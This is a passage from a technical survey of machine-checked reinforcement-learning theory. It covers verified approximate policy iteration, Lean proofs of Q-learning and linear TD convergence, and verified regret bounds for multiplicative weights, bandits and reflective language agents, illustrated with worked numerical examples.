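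All of these solvers store a number for every state. A network of 19 computers, each either working or broken, has 524,288 states. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) presents a solver that handles such cases by exploiting their structure. The computers form a ring, and whether one works at the next step depends only on its own state and its predecessor's. At each step an administrator can restart one computer or do nothing. The algorithm, which Guestrin and colleagues published in 2003, approximates the value function by a constant plus one weight for each working computer, so it needs 20 weights instead of 524,288 values.

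The weights that minimise the largest error can be found by solving a linear program, which means minimising a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The full program has two inequalities per state. Guestrin and colleagues construct an equivalent program that grows far more slowly as computers are added. With 10 computers it is larger than the full program, at 20,578 inequalities against 2,048, and it only becomes smaller from 15 computers on. With 19 computers it has 79,978 inequalities, while the full program has more than a million.

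Schäffeler and Abdulaziz didn't verify a linear-programming solver. They call an existing one, SoPlex, and check its answer with a certificate. Suppose the problem is to maximise $x + y$ subject to

$$x + 2y \le 4, \qquad 3x + y \le 7,$$

and the solver answers $x = 2$, $y = 1$, for a total of 3. It also supplies the multipliers 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.4, the second by 0.2, and adding them gives $x + y \le 3$, so no better answer exists. Checking this takes only a few multiplications, however hard it was to find the numbers. If the solver returns a wrong answer the check fails, and the user gets no result instead of a false one. The proof does assume that the solver gives the same answer whenever it gets the same problem.

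| Computers | States | Inequalities | Total time | Time in SoPlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4,378 | 1.9 s | 0.5 s |
| 11 | 2,048 | 25,258 | 12.4 s | 3.4 s |
| 15 | 32,768 | 48,778 | 34.7 s | 8.7 s |
| 19 | 524,288 | 79,978 | 92.2 s | 30.3 s |

The runs with 18 and 20 computers produced no result. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz explain that SoPlex can't find an exact rational solution for larger systems.

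The guarantee is weaker than for the small solvers. If the weights settle, the approximate values differ from the optimal ones by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the Bellman error. The program computes this error, which is the largest change that one more step of lookahead would make. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 18, so a Bellman error of 0.5 allows the values to be off by up to 9. The weights settled after five rounds in every successful run, but the benchmark tables list only sizes and times, not Bellman errors, so we can't judge from them how good the resulting policies were.

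Verification also revealed some small mistakes in the 2003 algorithm. One definition left out some of the variables a function depends on. The construction also introduces auxiliary variables for each part of the policy, and nothing prevented two parts from using the same name for different variables. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prevent this by adding a tag to each name. Their development has about 20,000 lines, two thirds of which deal with generating code.

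### MDPLib in Lean

MDPLib is a Lean library that was still under construction in 2026. Its documentation, *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, lists algorithms for robust and risk-averse MDPs as a goal. A robust policy should still do well if the model is somewhat wrong.

MDPLib defines its own finite probability distributions instead of using Mathlib's extensive probability theory, because Mathlib's definitions can't be executed, work only with real numbers, and don't include quantiles. Probabilities in MDPLib can be rational or real numbers. Every definition can be executed when they are rational, and the same theorems give the standard theory over the real numbers.

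MDPLib's proofs of the basic facts about probabilities and expectations are finished, including the averaging rule that makes expected value meet the join condition. Most of the material on value at risk is also finished. Value at risk is the worst outcome that remains after discarding the worst outcomes up to a chosen probability. If a job pays −1 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, its value at risk is −1 at the 10% level and 1 at the 30% level. MDPLib contains a program that computes this number, with a proof that it is correct. However, the library's main executable tests value at risk on sample data with separate code, so those tests don't check the verified program.

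The part about MDPs has barely begun. It defines finite MDPs and their histories and numbers the histories of each length, but the proof that the numbering includes every history exactly once is incomplete. For example, with 2 states and 2 actions there should be 2 · 4³ = 128 histories of three steps. The file on conditional value at risk consists of notes. The list of contents doesn't include a Bellman operator or value iteration.

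Adding the Bellman operator will need some care, because value at risk fails that condition. Suppose a fair coin decides between 10 for certain and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 otherwise. The overall probability of 0 is 0.2, so the value at risk at the 30% level is 10. Calculated step by step, however, it is 0, because the gamble is worth 0 and so is a coin toss between 0 and 10.

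### A known model and a given reward

All of these theorems assume that the agent can see which state it is in. If the owner can't tell whether the machine is broken without inspecting it, the problem is a partially observable MDP, which Schäffeler and Abdulaziz name as an important next step. The usual approach is to treat the owner's beliefs as the state. For example, a machine that was working has a 20% chance of being broken after one unobserved run, and a 36% chance after two. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the verified solvers can't handle them. But with finitely many actions and observations, only countably many beliefs are reachable from a given starting point, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove their fixed-point theorem for countable sets of states. The theorem should therefore apply once someone has proved that replacing hidden states with beliefs doesn't change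 the value of any policy.

The theorems also take the reward as given, and the solvers need every transition probability as an input. If someone types a breakdown probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, a verified solver will return 9.65 as the value of a working machine instead of 6.95. Its proof of correctness still holds, because 9.65 is the correct value for the probability entered. An owner who doesn't know the probability can either estimate it before using a solver or use a method such as Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience.

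## Convergence of Q-learning in Lean

Q-learning does not require estimates of the transition probabilities. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that its estimates converge to the right values. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved a version of this theorem in Lean and a similar one for linear temporal-difference (TD) learning. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* published Zhang's paper in 2026.

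### Learning one step at a time

Let $q(s,a)$ be the learner's estimate of what it is worth to take action $a$ in state $s$ and act optimally afterwards. When the learner takes $a$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, it changes this one estimate:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_b q(s',b) - q(s,a)\big)$$

The target, $r + \gamma \max_b q(s',b)$, is what the Bellman operator would compute if $s'$ were the only possible next state. The step size α determines how far the estimate moves towards it. For the machine that breaks down, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, three steps might go like this:

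| Step | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run, and the machine keeps working | 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1 | Running: 0.5 |
| Run, and the machine breaks | 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1 | Running: 0.75 |
| Repair | −1 + 0.9 · 0.75 = −0.325 | Repairing: −0.1625 |

The estimate for repairing is now lower than the estimate for waiting, which is still 0. The true values are 5.25 for repairing and 4.73 for waiting, so the learner has to try repairing again after its estimate for running has risen.

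Q-learning computes its target as if the learner will take the best next action, whatever it actually does. The behaviour policy, the rule that picks actions during learning, can therefore be a coin toss, and the learner can still learn the values of the optimal policy.

Linear TD learning evaluates one fixed policy. It describes each state by a list of features $x(s)$, estimates the state's value as the weighted sum $x(s)\cdot w$, and adjusts the weights:

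$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, x(s')\cdot w - x(s)\cdot w\big)\,x(s)$$

Suppose the owner always runs a working machine and repairs a broken one, and the only feature is 1 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. If the machine keeps working for two steps, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then, with a target of 1.45, to 0.975. In the long run, the weight settles where its average change is zero, which is when $1 + 0.72w - w = 0$, so $w$ is about 3.57.

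The true value of a working machine is 6.95, which this single weight could have matched exactly. But the feature fixes the estimated value of a broken machine at 0, and that error spreads to the working state's estimate through the target. So when linear TD converges, its fixed point can be far from the true value function. With a separate feature for each state, the fixed point is the true value function.

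### The theorem and its conditions

Zhang's theorem for Q-learning covers finite sets of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a reward that depends only on the state and action. It has four further conditions:

- The behaviour policy never changes.
- The chain of state–action pairs is irreducible, so the learner can get from any pair to any other.
- The chain is aperiodic, so the possible return times to a pair have no common divisor above 1.
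- The step size at step $t$ is $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^\nu$, with $2/3 < \nu < 1$.

Then, with probability one, every estimate converges to the optimal value of its pair.

The conditions for linear TD are the same, except that the chain consists of states and no feature may be a linear combination of the others. The learner also receives the policy's average reward in each state, not the reward of the action it took. This makes no difference for a deterministic policy.

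Zhang proves both results for independent samples too. There, each update uses a fresh draw from the chain's long-run distribution, as if someone reset the machine to a random state before every step. This allows any positive step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro condition:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The first part lets the estimates move as far as necessary, and the second makes the accumulated noise shrink to zero. For step sizes of the form above, the condition allows every exponent greater than 1/2 and at most 1.

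An owner who tosses a coin for every action meets the conditions on the chain, but one who always runs and repairs does not, because resting and waiting never occur. If the machine can break beyond repair, no behaviour policy satisfies irreducibility. The robot that alternates between two rooms whatever it does violates aperiodicity, because it can return to a room only after an even number of steps.

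### Mistakes in published proofs

Convergence of Q-learning itself was not in doubt. Zhang's motivation is the record of the ODE method, on which most proofs of this kind rely. It replaces the learner's small random steps with a differential equation that follows their average direction, then shows that the learner stays close to the equation's solution. The details are easy to get wrong, and Zhang lists three documented cases:

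- Degris, White and Sutton published a convergence proof for an off-policy actor-critic method in 2012. According to their own erratum, one major result in the accepted version is entirely wrong.
- Wan, Naik and Sutton pointed out in 2021 that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had only a pseudoproof of their main result on learning with average rewards.
- The second edition of Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation states and fixes a major gap in the first.

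Zhang adds that experts know of further gaps that nobody has written up. None of the three listed cases concerns linear TD or Q-learning with a table of values, so the Lean theorem corrects no known mistake. Future proofs about the more error-prone algorithms can reuse the tools developed for it. Zhang avoided differential equations, mainly because Mathlib has few results about them.

### A probability for every infinite path

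Suppose the machine starts out working and the owner chooses every action by tossing a coin. On the path where the machine never breaks, the estimate for repairing stays at 0 forever, so the estimates don't converge to the right values. The theorem still holds because this path has probability 0, since the machine survives each step with probability 0.9 and $0.9^n$ goes to 0. Expressing this in Lean requires a probability distribution over infinite paths.

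Zhang's formalisation gets its distribution over infinite sequences from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, as Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's Isabelle library does. The theorem states that exactly one such distribution agrees with the given step-by-step probabilities. Etienne Marion had already proved it in Mathlib for rules that depend on the whole history, and Zhang specialises it to Markov chains. Each item in Zhang's sequences is a complete transition, with the state and action at both ends, because the update depends on where the step began and where it led.

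This generality makes even a basic fact long to prove. Given the current state, the expected value of a function of the state $k$ steps ahead is the function's average, weighted by the probabilities in the $k$th power of the transition matrix. This is obvious on paper, but in Lean, Zhang had to derive it from the abstract definition of conditional expectation and the details of Marion's construction. The derivation took about 1,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the project.

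### A measure of error that shrinks on average

With a coin-tossing owner, the machine works 5/6 of the time in the long run. Running and resting therefore each make up 5/12 of all steps, and repairing and waiting 1/12 each. If $d(s,a)$ is this long-run share and $\bar q(s,a)$ is the average target for the pair, the average update moves $q$ towards

$$f(q)(s,a) = q(s,a) + d(s,a)\,\big(\bar q(s,a) - q(s,a)\big).$$

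A fraction $1-d$ of the old error remains in $f(q)$, and the target adds at most $d\gamma$ times the largest error in $q$. The largest error in $f(q)$ is therefore at most $\gamma'$ times the largest error in $q$, where $\gamma' = 1 - d_{\min}(1-\gamma)$ and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $d$. For the machine, $\gamma'$ is about 0.992.

The largest error is an awkward quantity for the rest of the proof, because it has a kink wherever two errors tie. Zhang needs a smooth measure, for which the effect of a small random step is a linear term plus at most a multiple of the step's squared length. With $e = q - q_*$ for the errors, the proof uses

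$$\varphi(e) = \tfrac12 \lVert e \rVert_p^2, \qquad \lVert e \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |e_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As $p$ grows, $\lVert e \rVert_p$ approaches the largest error, and with $N$ state–action pairs it is never more than $N^{1/p}$ times as large. The rate at which φ changes in the direction of the average update is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\langle \nabla\varphi(e),\, f(q) - q\rangle &= \langle \nabla\varphi(e),\, f(q) - q_*\rangle - \lVert e \rVert_p^2\\
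&\le \lVert e \rVert_p\,\lVert f(q) - q_* \rVert_p - \lVert e \rVert_p^2\\
&\le -\big(1 - \gamma' N^{1/p}\big)\,\lVert e \rVert_p^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses Hölder's inequality, and the third uses the bound on the largest error. If $p$ is large enough, the bracket is positive and the average update always reduces φ, so φ is a Lyapunov function. The machine has four pairs, so $p$ must be at least 166. For linear TD, $p = 2$ is enough.

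Now add the noise. If $z_n$ is the value of φ after $n$ updates, and the noise averages to zero given the past, then for large enough $n$ and some positive constants $c$ and $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1} \mid \text{past}] \le (1 - c\,\alpha_n)\,z_n + C\alpha_n^2.$$

### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its current value. If it is also non-negative, it converges with probability one. The sequence $z_n$ isn't quite a supermartingale, because of the term $C\alpha_n^2$. In 1971 Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund proved a theorem for such near misses, which Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, state as follows. Let $z_n$, $a_n$, $x_n$ and $y_n$ be non-negative and known at step $n$, with

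$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1} \mid \text{past}] \le (1 + a_n)\,z_n + x_n - y_n.$$

If $\sum a_n$ and $\sum x_n$ are finite with probability one, then with probability one $z_n$ converges to a finite limit and $\sum y_n$ is finite.

Zhang proves only the case that the learners need, with $a_n = 0$, $x_n = C\alpha_n^2$ and $y_n$ equal to $z_n$ times the step size (rescaled to absorb $c$). This case holds because $z_n$ plus the sum of the $y$'s so far, minus the sum of the $x$'s so far, is a supermartingale that can't fall below $-\sum x_n$, so it converges. The sum of the $y$'s therefore can't go to infinity, and since it never decreases, it converges too, and so does $z_n$. If the limit of $z_n$ were some $\zeta > 0$, then $z_n$ would eventually stay above $\zeta/2$, and $\sum \alpha_n z_n$ would be infinite because $\sum \alpha_n$ is. The limit must therefore be 0.

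The square on the last $\alpha_n$ is essential. Liu and colleagues give an example where the extra term is $\alpha_n$ instead, with $\alpha_n = (n+1)^{-3/4}$. At each step $z_n$ shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha_n$ and then, with probability $1/(n+1)$, jumps up by $(n+1)^{1/4}$. The jump adds $\alpha_n$ on average, but with probability one infinitely many jumps occur and their size grows without bound, so $z_n$ is unbounded.

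### From one long run to nearly independent blocks

With independent samples, the noise averages to zero at every step and the proof is complete. When the learner follows a single machine, the samples are dependent. A machine that works now will work at the next step with probability 0.9, which is more than its long-run share of 5/6. The next update is therefore biased given the past, by an amount of order $\alpha_n$, as in the example with the jumps.

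The bias fades as one looks further ahead. From either state, the machine works at the next step with probability at least 0.5 and is broken with probability at least 0.1. Two machines in different states thus have at least 60% of their next-step distribution in common, and the difference between them shrinks to 40% with each step:

| Steps ahead | Chance of working, if working now | Chance of working, if broken now |
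|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.78 |

Zhang proves that every finite, irreducible and aperiodic chain has such a common part after some number of steps. Running the chain for that many steps therefore shrinks the distance between any two distributions by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem, also used for value iteration, then gives a unique long-run distribution, which the chain approaches geometrically fast.

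To use this, Zhang formalises a technique that Qian and colleagues developed in 2024, called skeleton iterates. It looks at the estimates only at certain anchor times and treats everything between two anchors as one big step, whose size β is the sum of the step sizes in the block. The total change over a block has three parts:

- the average update, calculated from the estimates at the start of the block;
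- the difference between the samples and the best prediction of them at the start of the block, which averages to zero;
- a remainder, which exists because the chain takes time to forget its state and because the estimates move during the block.

The first source of the remainder contributes a term of order α, since the bias fades geometrically, and the second contributes a term of order β². The Robbins–Siegmund argument requires the whole remainder to be of order β², so each block must be long enough that α is at most a constant times β². With ν = 0.8, the step size near step 10,000 is about 0.0006, and a block of 40 steps has a β of about 0.025, so β² is also about 0.0006.

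This requirement also explains the exponent 2/3. If β is about $\sqrt{\alpha}$, a block near step $t$ is about $t^{\nu/2}$ steps long, so the $m$th anchor comes at around step $m^{2/(2-\nu)}$ and the $m$th block has a β of around $m^{-\nu/(2-\nu)}$. The squares of these β values have a finite sum only if $2\nu/(2-\nu) > 1$, which means $\nu > 2/3$. Zhang calls the range an artefact of the proof technique. Qian and colleagues have also proved the case $\nu = 1$ on paper, and Zhang expects it to be straightforward to add.

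In the last step, Zhang shows that the estimates can't move far between anchors, using a discrete version of Gronwall's inequality, a standard bound on how fast errors can compound.

### The earlier route through Dvoretzky's theorem

Two earlier projects started from a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. It concerns a sequence of estimates of the form

$$x_{n+1} = T_n(x_1,\dots,x_n) + W_n,$$

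where $T_n$ is the intended update and $W_n$ is noise with an average of zero given the past. The estimates converge to $x_*$ with probability one if the variances of the noise have a finite sum and

$$|T_n(x_1,\dots,x_n) - x_*| \le \max\big(a_n,\; (1+b_n)\,|x_n - x_*| - c_n\big)$$

for non-negative numbers with $a_n \to 0$, $\sum b_n < \infty$ and $\sum c_n = \infty$. Apart from a slight expansion $b_n$, every update must bring the estimate closer by $c_n$ until it is within $a_n$ of the target.

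In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, Vajjha, Trager and colleagues (2022) proved this in Coq for real-valued estimates, along with an extended version in which $a_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ can be random. Q-learning needs the extended version because the learner's random path determines which estimate it updates. They planned to use the theorem to prove that Q-learning converges, but did not do so in that paper. *FormalML*, their Coq library, now includes the martingale convergence theorem, so someone could follow Zhang's approach in Coq as well.

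In *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, Chevallier (2024) did the same in Isabelle and also defined Q-learning. Chevallier first considered the original proof by Watkins and Dayan, which turns the learner's records into a deck of cards, one for each step, with the latest on top. To act in this artificial world, one goes down the deck, discarding cards for other states and actions. A card for the current state and action takes effect with probability α and is otherwise discarded. If no card takes effect, the reward is the initial estimate.

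After the first two steps of the machine example, running has a 50% chance of using the top card and a 25% chance of using the one below. Both cards give a reward of 1 and lead to states worth 0, so running is worth 0.75 in the card world, which equals the learner's estimate. The proof shows that the card world's values always equal the learner's estimates, and that the card world comes to resemble the real one as the deck grows. Chevallier rejected this approach because the card world has infinitely many states and its definitions would have no other use.

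At least as printed in the thesis, the Isabelle version of Dvoretzky's theorem assumes that the noise $Y_n$ is determined by $X_0, \dots, X_n$ and that its average given those variables is 0. But anything determined by those variables equals its own average given them, so $Y_n$ must be 0 with probability one. The theorem is true but covers only processes without noise, and the extended version has the same two assumptions. Vajjha and colleagues avoid this by letting the noise become known one step later, together with $X_{n+1}$. The same change should repair the Isabelle version, since the argument only needs each noise term to be known by the next step.

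Chevallier considers a proof for Q-learning "very close" once Dvoretzky's theorem is available. Zhang disagrees, because of the step sizes. In early versions of Q-learning, each state–action pair had its own counter, and the step size depended on how often the learner had visited that pair. The modern rule, which Chevallier also formalises, uses one clock for all pairs. Dvoretzky's theorem then requires

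$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,\mathbb{1}[(S_t,A_t) = (s,a)] = \infty$$

for every pair, where the indicator is 1 when the learner visits the pair and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many visits aren't enough. If the owner repaired the machine only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the $k$th repair would have a step size of about $1/k^{1.6}$ with ν = 0.8. These add up to a finite total, so the initial estimate would never wash out. With a counter, the $k$th repair would have a step size of about $1/k^{0.8}$, and the total would be infinite.

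In an irreducible chain, every pair comes up in a fixed share of the steps, so the sum is infinite. But proving this requires a probability distribution over infinite paths, which Zhang's development has and Chevallier's lacks.

This gap is worth closing because the older route gives a stronger theorem for Q-learning. Given the learner's current state and action, the only remaining noise comes from the next state, and it averages to zero without any mixing. The proof would therefore need neither blocks nor aperiodicity, and would allow every exponent in (1/2, 1]. The older route wouldn't help with linear TD, to which, as Zhang points out, Dvoretzky's theorem does not apply.

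### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem guarantees convergence for both ν = 0.7 and ν = 0.8, but it doesn't establish how long convergence takes. For the coin-tossing owner, a rough calculation that replaces the noisy updates with their averages suggests that the estimate for running needs about 60,000 steps to come within 10% of its true value if ν = 0.7, and about 2 million if ν = 0.8.

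Pen-and-paper proofs of convergence rates for Q-learning go back at least to a 1997 result by Csaba Szepesvári. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Liu, Xie and Zhang, gives sharper rates for a general class of algorithms with Markovian samples. Zhang expects rates to be straightforward to formalise, but the main results listed in Zhang's Lean repository are still the four convergence theorems, two for each algorithm.

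The theorem also concerns exact real numbers, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors. Lean marks the linear TD update as noncomputable, so there is no program to run.

Practical learners usually rely increasingly on their own estimates to choose actions, for instance by taking the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The behaviour policy then changes with the estimates, and so does the Markov chain, which no longer has a single long-run distribution. Zhang expects that the framework will need major changes to handle this case, SARSA (a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the learner actually takes next), and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

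The machine-checked results are even further from covering neural networks. The Q-learning theorem assumes a separate table entry for every state–action pair, and the linear TD theorem covers weighted features but applies only to evaluating a fixed policy. Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that the estimates can diverge when Q-learning is combined with weighted features. They stay bounded with a suitable behaviour policy and suitable step sizes, and Liu and colleagues prove on paper how fast the estimates approach a bounded set. Their proof extends the Robbins–Siegmund theorem to the case where the extra term is of order $\alpha_n$. The extension also assumes a limit on how far $z_n$ can move in one step, which rules out the growing jumps in their counterexample.

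Finally, the theorem covers the learner's estimates but not its choice of actions. The estimates eventually become accurate enough to identify the best action in each state, but the coin-tossing owner keeps tossing coins and earns an average of 1/3 per step, while an owner who always runs and repairs earns 2/3.

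## Regret bounds for agents that learn while acting

After 10,000 steps, the coin-tossing owner is about 3,333 behind an owner who always runs and repairs, however accurate its estimates have become. Even convergence to the optimal policy wouldn't limit how much a learner loses before it gets there. A learner that acts perfectly after a hundred random steps converges, but so does one that takes a million random steps first.

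Regret counts the losses themselves. It is the learner's total cost over $T$ steps minus the total cost of the best member of a fixed comparison class:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{cost}_t(\text{learner}) \;-\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{cost}_t(\pi)$$

A learner has "no regret" if the average $R_T/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows. Li's safe-exploration listing needed a definition like this one. A no-regret learner needn't converge. For example, a learner might make a mistake that adds 1 to its regret at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It never stops making mistakes, but after 10,000 steps its total regret is only 100, or 0.01 per step.

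### Multiplicative weights

Suppose a robot picks one of several corridors every morning, and in the evening it learns the delay in each of them, including the ones it didn't take. The delays can follow any pattern, and an opponent who has read the robot's program may even choose them. The robot has to randomise, because such an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule by blocking whichever corridor the robot is about to take. With two corridors, a deterministic robot then has a delay of 1 every day, while one of the corridors is clear at least half the time.

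The multiplicative weights algorithm gives each action a weight of 1 and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. It then multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta c$, where $c$ is the action's latest cost and η is a learning rate of at most 1/2. With η = 0.5 and two corridors, three days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of taking A, B | Cost of A, B | New weights of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
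| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 1 |
| 3 | 1/5, 4/5 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.5 |

The robot's expected cost is 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.8 = 1.63. Always taking B would have cost 1, so the regret is 0.63.

The proof that regret stays small tracks the total weight $W_t$. Let $\zeta_t$ be the expected cost on day $t$. Each update shrinks the total by exactly that cost times η:

$$W_{t+1} = \sum_a w_t(a)\,\big(1 - \eta\, c_t(a)\big) = W_t\,(1 - \eta\,\zeta_t) \le W_t\, e^{-\eta \zeta_t}$$

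With $n$ actions the total starts at $n$, so it ends at no more than $n\,e^{-\eta \sum \zeta_t}$. A learner that pays a lot therefore ends up with little total weight. But the total can't be lower than the weight of the best single action. If that action's costs add up to OPT, the inequality $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$ for $x \le 1/2$ shows that its final weight is at least $e^{-\eta\,\mathrm{OPT} - \eta^2 T}$. Comparing the two bounds and taking logarithms gives

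$$\sum_t \zeta_t - \mathrm{OPT} \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \eta T.$$

*Verified Learning Without Regret* (Merten, Bagnall and Stewart, 2018) checks this argument in Coq for costs between −1 and 1. With $n$ actions, $T$ rounds and learning rate $\eta$, its theorem bounds the regret per round by $\eta + \ln n/(\eta T)$. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln n / T}$ minimizes this bound, giving $2\sqrt{\ln n/T}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.030 per round, or 303 in total. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, and ten million actions would raise it only to 0.080 per round.

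Their work also includes a runnable program, which stores each number exactly as an integer divided by a power of 2. It therefore can't use the best learning rate, which is irrational, but a second theorem covers rates that are slightly off. In the example, η = 1/64 gives 0.03036 instead of 0.03035. Merten and colleagues connect the program to the regret theorem in stages, proving at each stage that the faster version can only do what the more abstract one could. Coq then generates OCaml code, and a small piece of unverified OCaml sends and receives the messages. Storing numbers exactly also makes them long. Each cost of 1 multiplies a weight by 63/64 and adds six binary digits, so after 10,000 such rounds the weight has 60,000 digits.

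Merten and colleagues wanted to apply the theorem to networks in which many agents choose routes or servers at once. If every agent runs the algorithm, their average behaviour approaches a state in which none of them would gain much by switching to one fixed action. For routing games with linear delays, the total delay in such a state is at most 2.5 times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks as regret falls. They machine-checked every step from the algorithm to the bound on total delay.

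*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) proves similar regret bounds in Lean for Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights with an exponential update, and for online gradient descent. It does not formalize its probabilistic statements.

### Bandits

A robot that chooses a corridor usually learns only how that corridor turned out. Problems with this kind of feedback are called bandit problems, after slot machines, and the actions are called arms. Merten and colleagues left bandit problems to future work.

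In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution. The gap of an arm is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard decomposition of regret, in which $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $a$:

$$R_T = \sum_a N_T(a)\,\Delta(a)$$

Suppose three corridors are clear 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, and in 100 trips the robot takes them 80, 15 and 5 times. Its regret is 15 · 0.1 + 5 · 0.4 = 3.5. The formula uses mean rewards, so a lucky run in a bad corridor doesn't reduce the regret. The regret is still random, because the robot's choices depend on what happened on earlier trips.

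*Bandit algorithms in Lean*, by Degenne and Rauber, seems to contain the strongest Lean result on standard bandit algorithms. It proves regret bounds for two algorithms. Explore-Then-Commit tries every arm a set number of times and then sticks with the one with the best average. If the number of trials is fixed, there is always some chance of committing to the wrong arm and losing that arm's gap on every later round, so the number of trials has to grow with $T$. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) never commits to an arm. It adds a bonus to each arm's average, which shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more often, and picks the arm with the highest total. In the textbook analysis, an arm with gap $\Delta$ is unlikely to have the highest total after a number of pulls proportional to $\log T/\Delta^2$, so it contributes regret proportional to $\log T/\Delta$.

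*Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, the text accompanying the LeanBandits project, uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to build a distribution over infinite sequences of arms and rewards, as Zhang did for Q-learning. A policy must be a function of the finite history so far, so its type prevents it from depending on future rewards.

The analysis also needs to treat the rewards from one arm as independent draws. This needs justification because a learner may drop an arm after a few bad results, so the number of rewards it receives depends on their values. LeanBandits therefore works with the reward from the $n$th pull of each arm, and substitutes a fresh independent draw if the learner never pulls the arm that often. The resulting rewards for each arm are independent and follow that arm's reward distribution.

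Faber's *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (2025) also covers regret bounds for UCB, in Isabelle. Another Lean project, *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026), covers a more general setting in which the mean reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. Its regret bound grows like $d\sqrt{T\log T}$. The code has no `sorry`, but it relies on 12 axioms that state standard facts about matrices without proving them.

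None of these Lean proofs comes with a verified program like the Coq one. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap*, the plan for a wider library that includes the bandit proofs, lists connecting specifications to executable code as a goal.

### Regret over an agent's own history

The regret bound for multiplicative weights holds even when the environment reacts to the learner. The Coq proof handles this case by treating the recorded costs as a fixed list and defining the best fixed action as the one with the lowest total cost on that list. However, the environment might have produced different costs if the learner had acted differently, so this total may not be what the learner would have incurred by always playing that action.

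Suppose the machine from the earlier sections is broken and its owner always waits. At every recorded step, waiting earned 0 and repairing would have earned −1, so waiting was the best fixed action and the owner has no regret. Yet an owner who repaired the machine and ran it would have earned about 2/3 per step. In 2012 Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what another policy would have earned, including the effects of that policy's actions on later steps. By this measure, the waiting owner's regret is about 2/3 per step.

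A theorem of this kind now exists in Lean for a class of language agents. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, study agents that learn without changing the weights of their language model. (This is Zhongnian Li, not the Li of the expected-utility proofs.) The agent reflects on feedback, writes down rules or small programs, called cards, and uses them in later tasks. Each task has a loss between 0 and 1. If $J_T(\mu)$ is the expected total loss of procedure μ over $T$ tasks, the counterfactual regret of agent $A$ is

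$$R_T = \sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} \big(J_T(A) - J_T(\mu)\big).$$

Every procedure in the class $\mathcal{M}$ starts from the same conditions and faces the same environment, but has its own memory and must stay within its own budget. It can't use a card just because the agent wrote it. Each procedure is also completely fixed in advance, so the agent isn't compared with whatever would have been best given the random outcomes.

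### From choosing cards to a bound for the whole agent

The proof begins with an idealised algorithm that chooses among a growing library of cards by a version of multiplicative weights. It sees the loss only of the card it used, so it has to estimate the others. If it picks a card with probability 0.1 and the loss is 0.5, it records a loss of 5 for that card, and when it picks another card it records 0. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The regret from choosing cards is at most

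$$\frac{C}{\eta} + \frac{\eta V}{2}.$$

$C$ measures how hard the comparison sequence of cards is to find. If ten cards start with equal weights, $C$ can be as low as ln 10 for a sequence that stays on one card, and switching between cards raises it. $V$ bounds the sum of the squared estimates, weighted by the cards' probabilities. With ten cards and feedback on every task, each task adds at most 10 to $V$. Over 10,000 tasks, the best η gives a bound of about 679. If the algorithm saw every card's loss, each task would add at most 1, and the bound would be about 215.

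The real agent needn't run this algorithm, so the theorem has to account for every difference between the two. The proof splits the gap between the agent's loss and the comparison procedure's loss into eight consecutive differences. The selection bound covers one of them, and the user of the theorem has to supply bounds for the other seven. The result is

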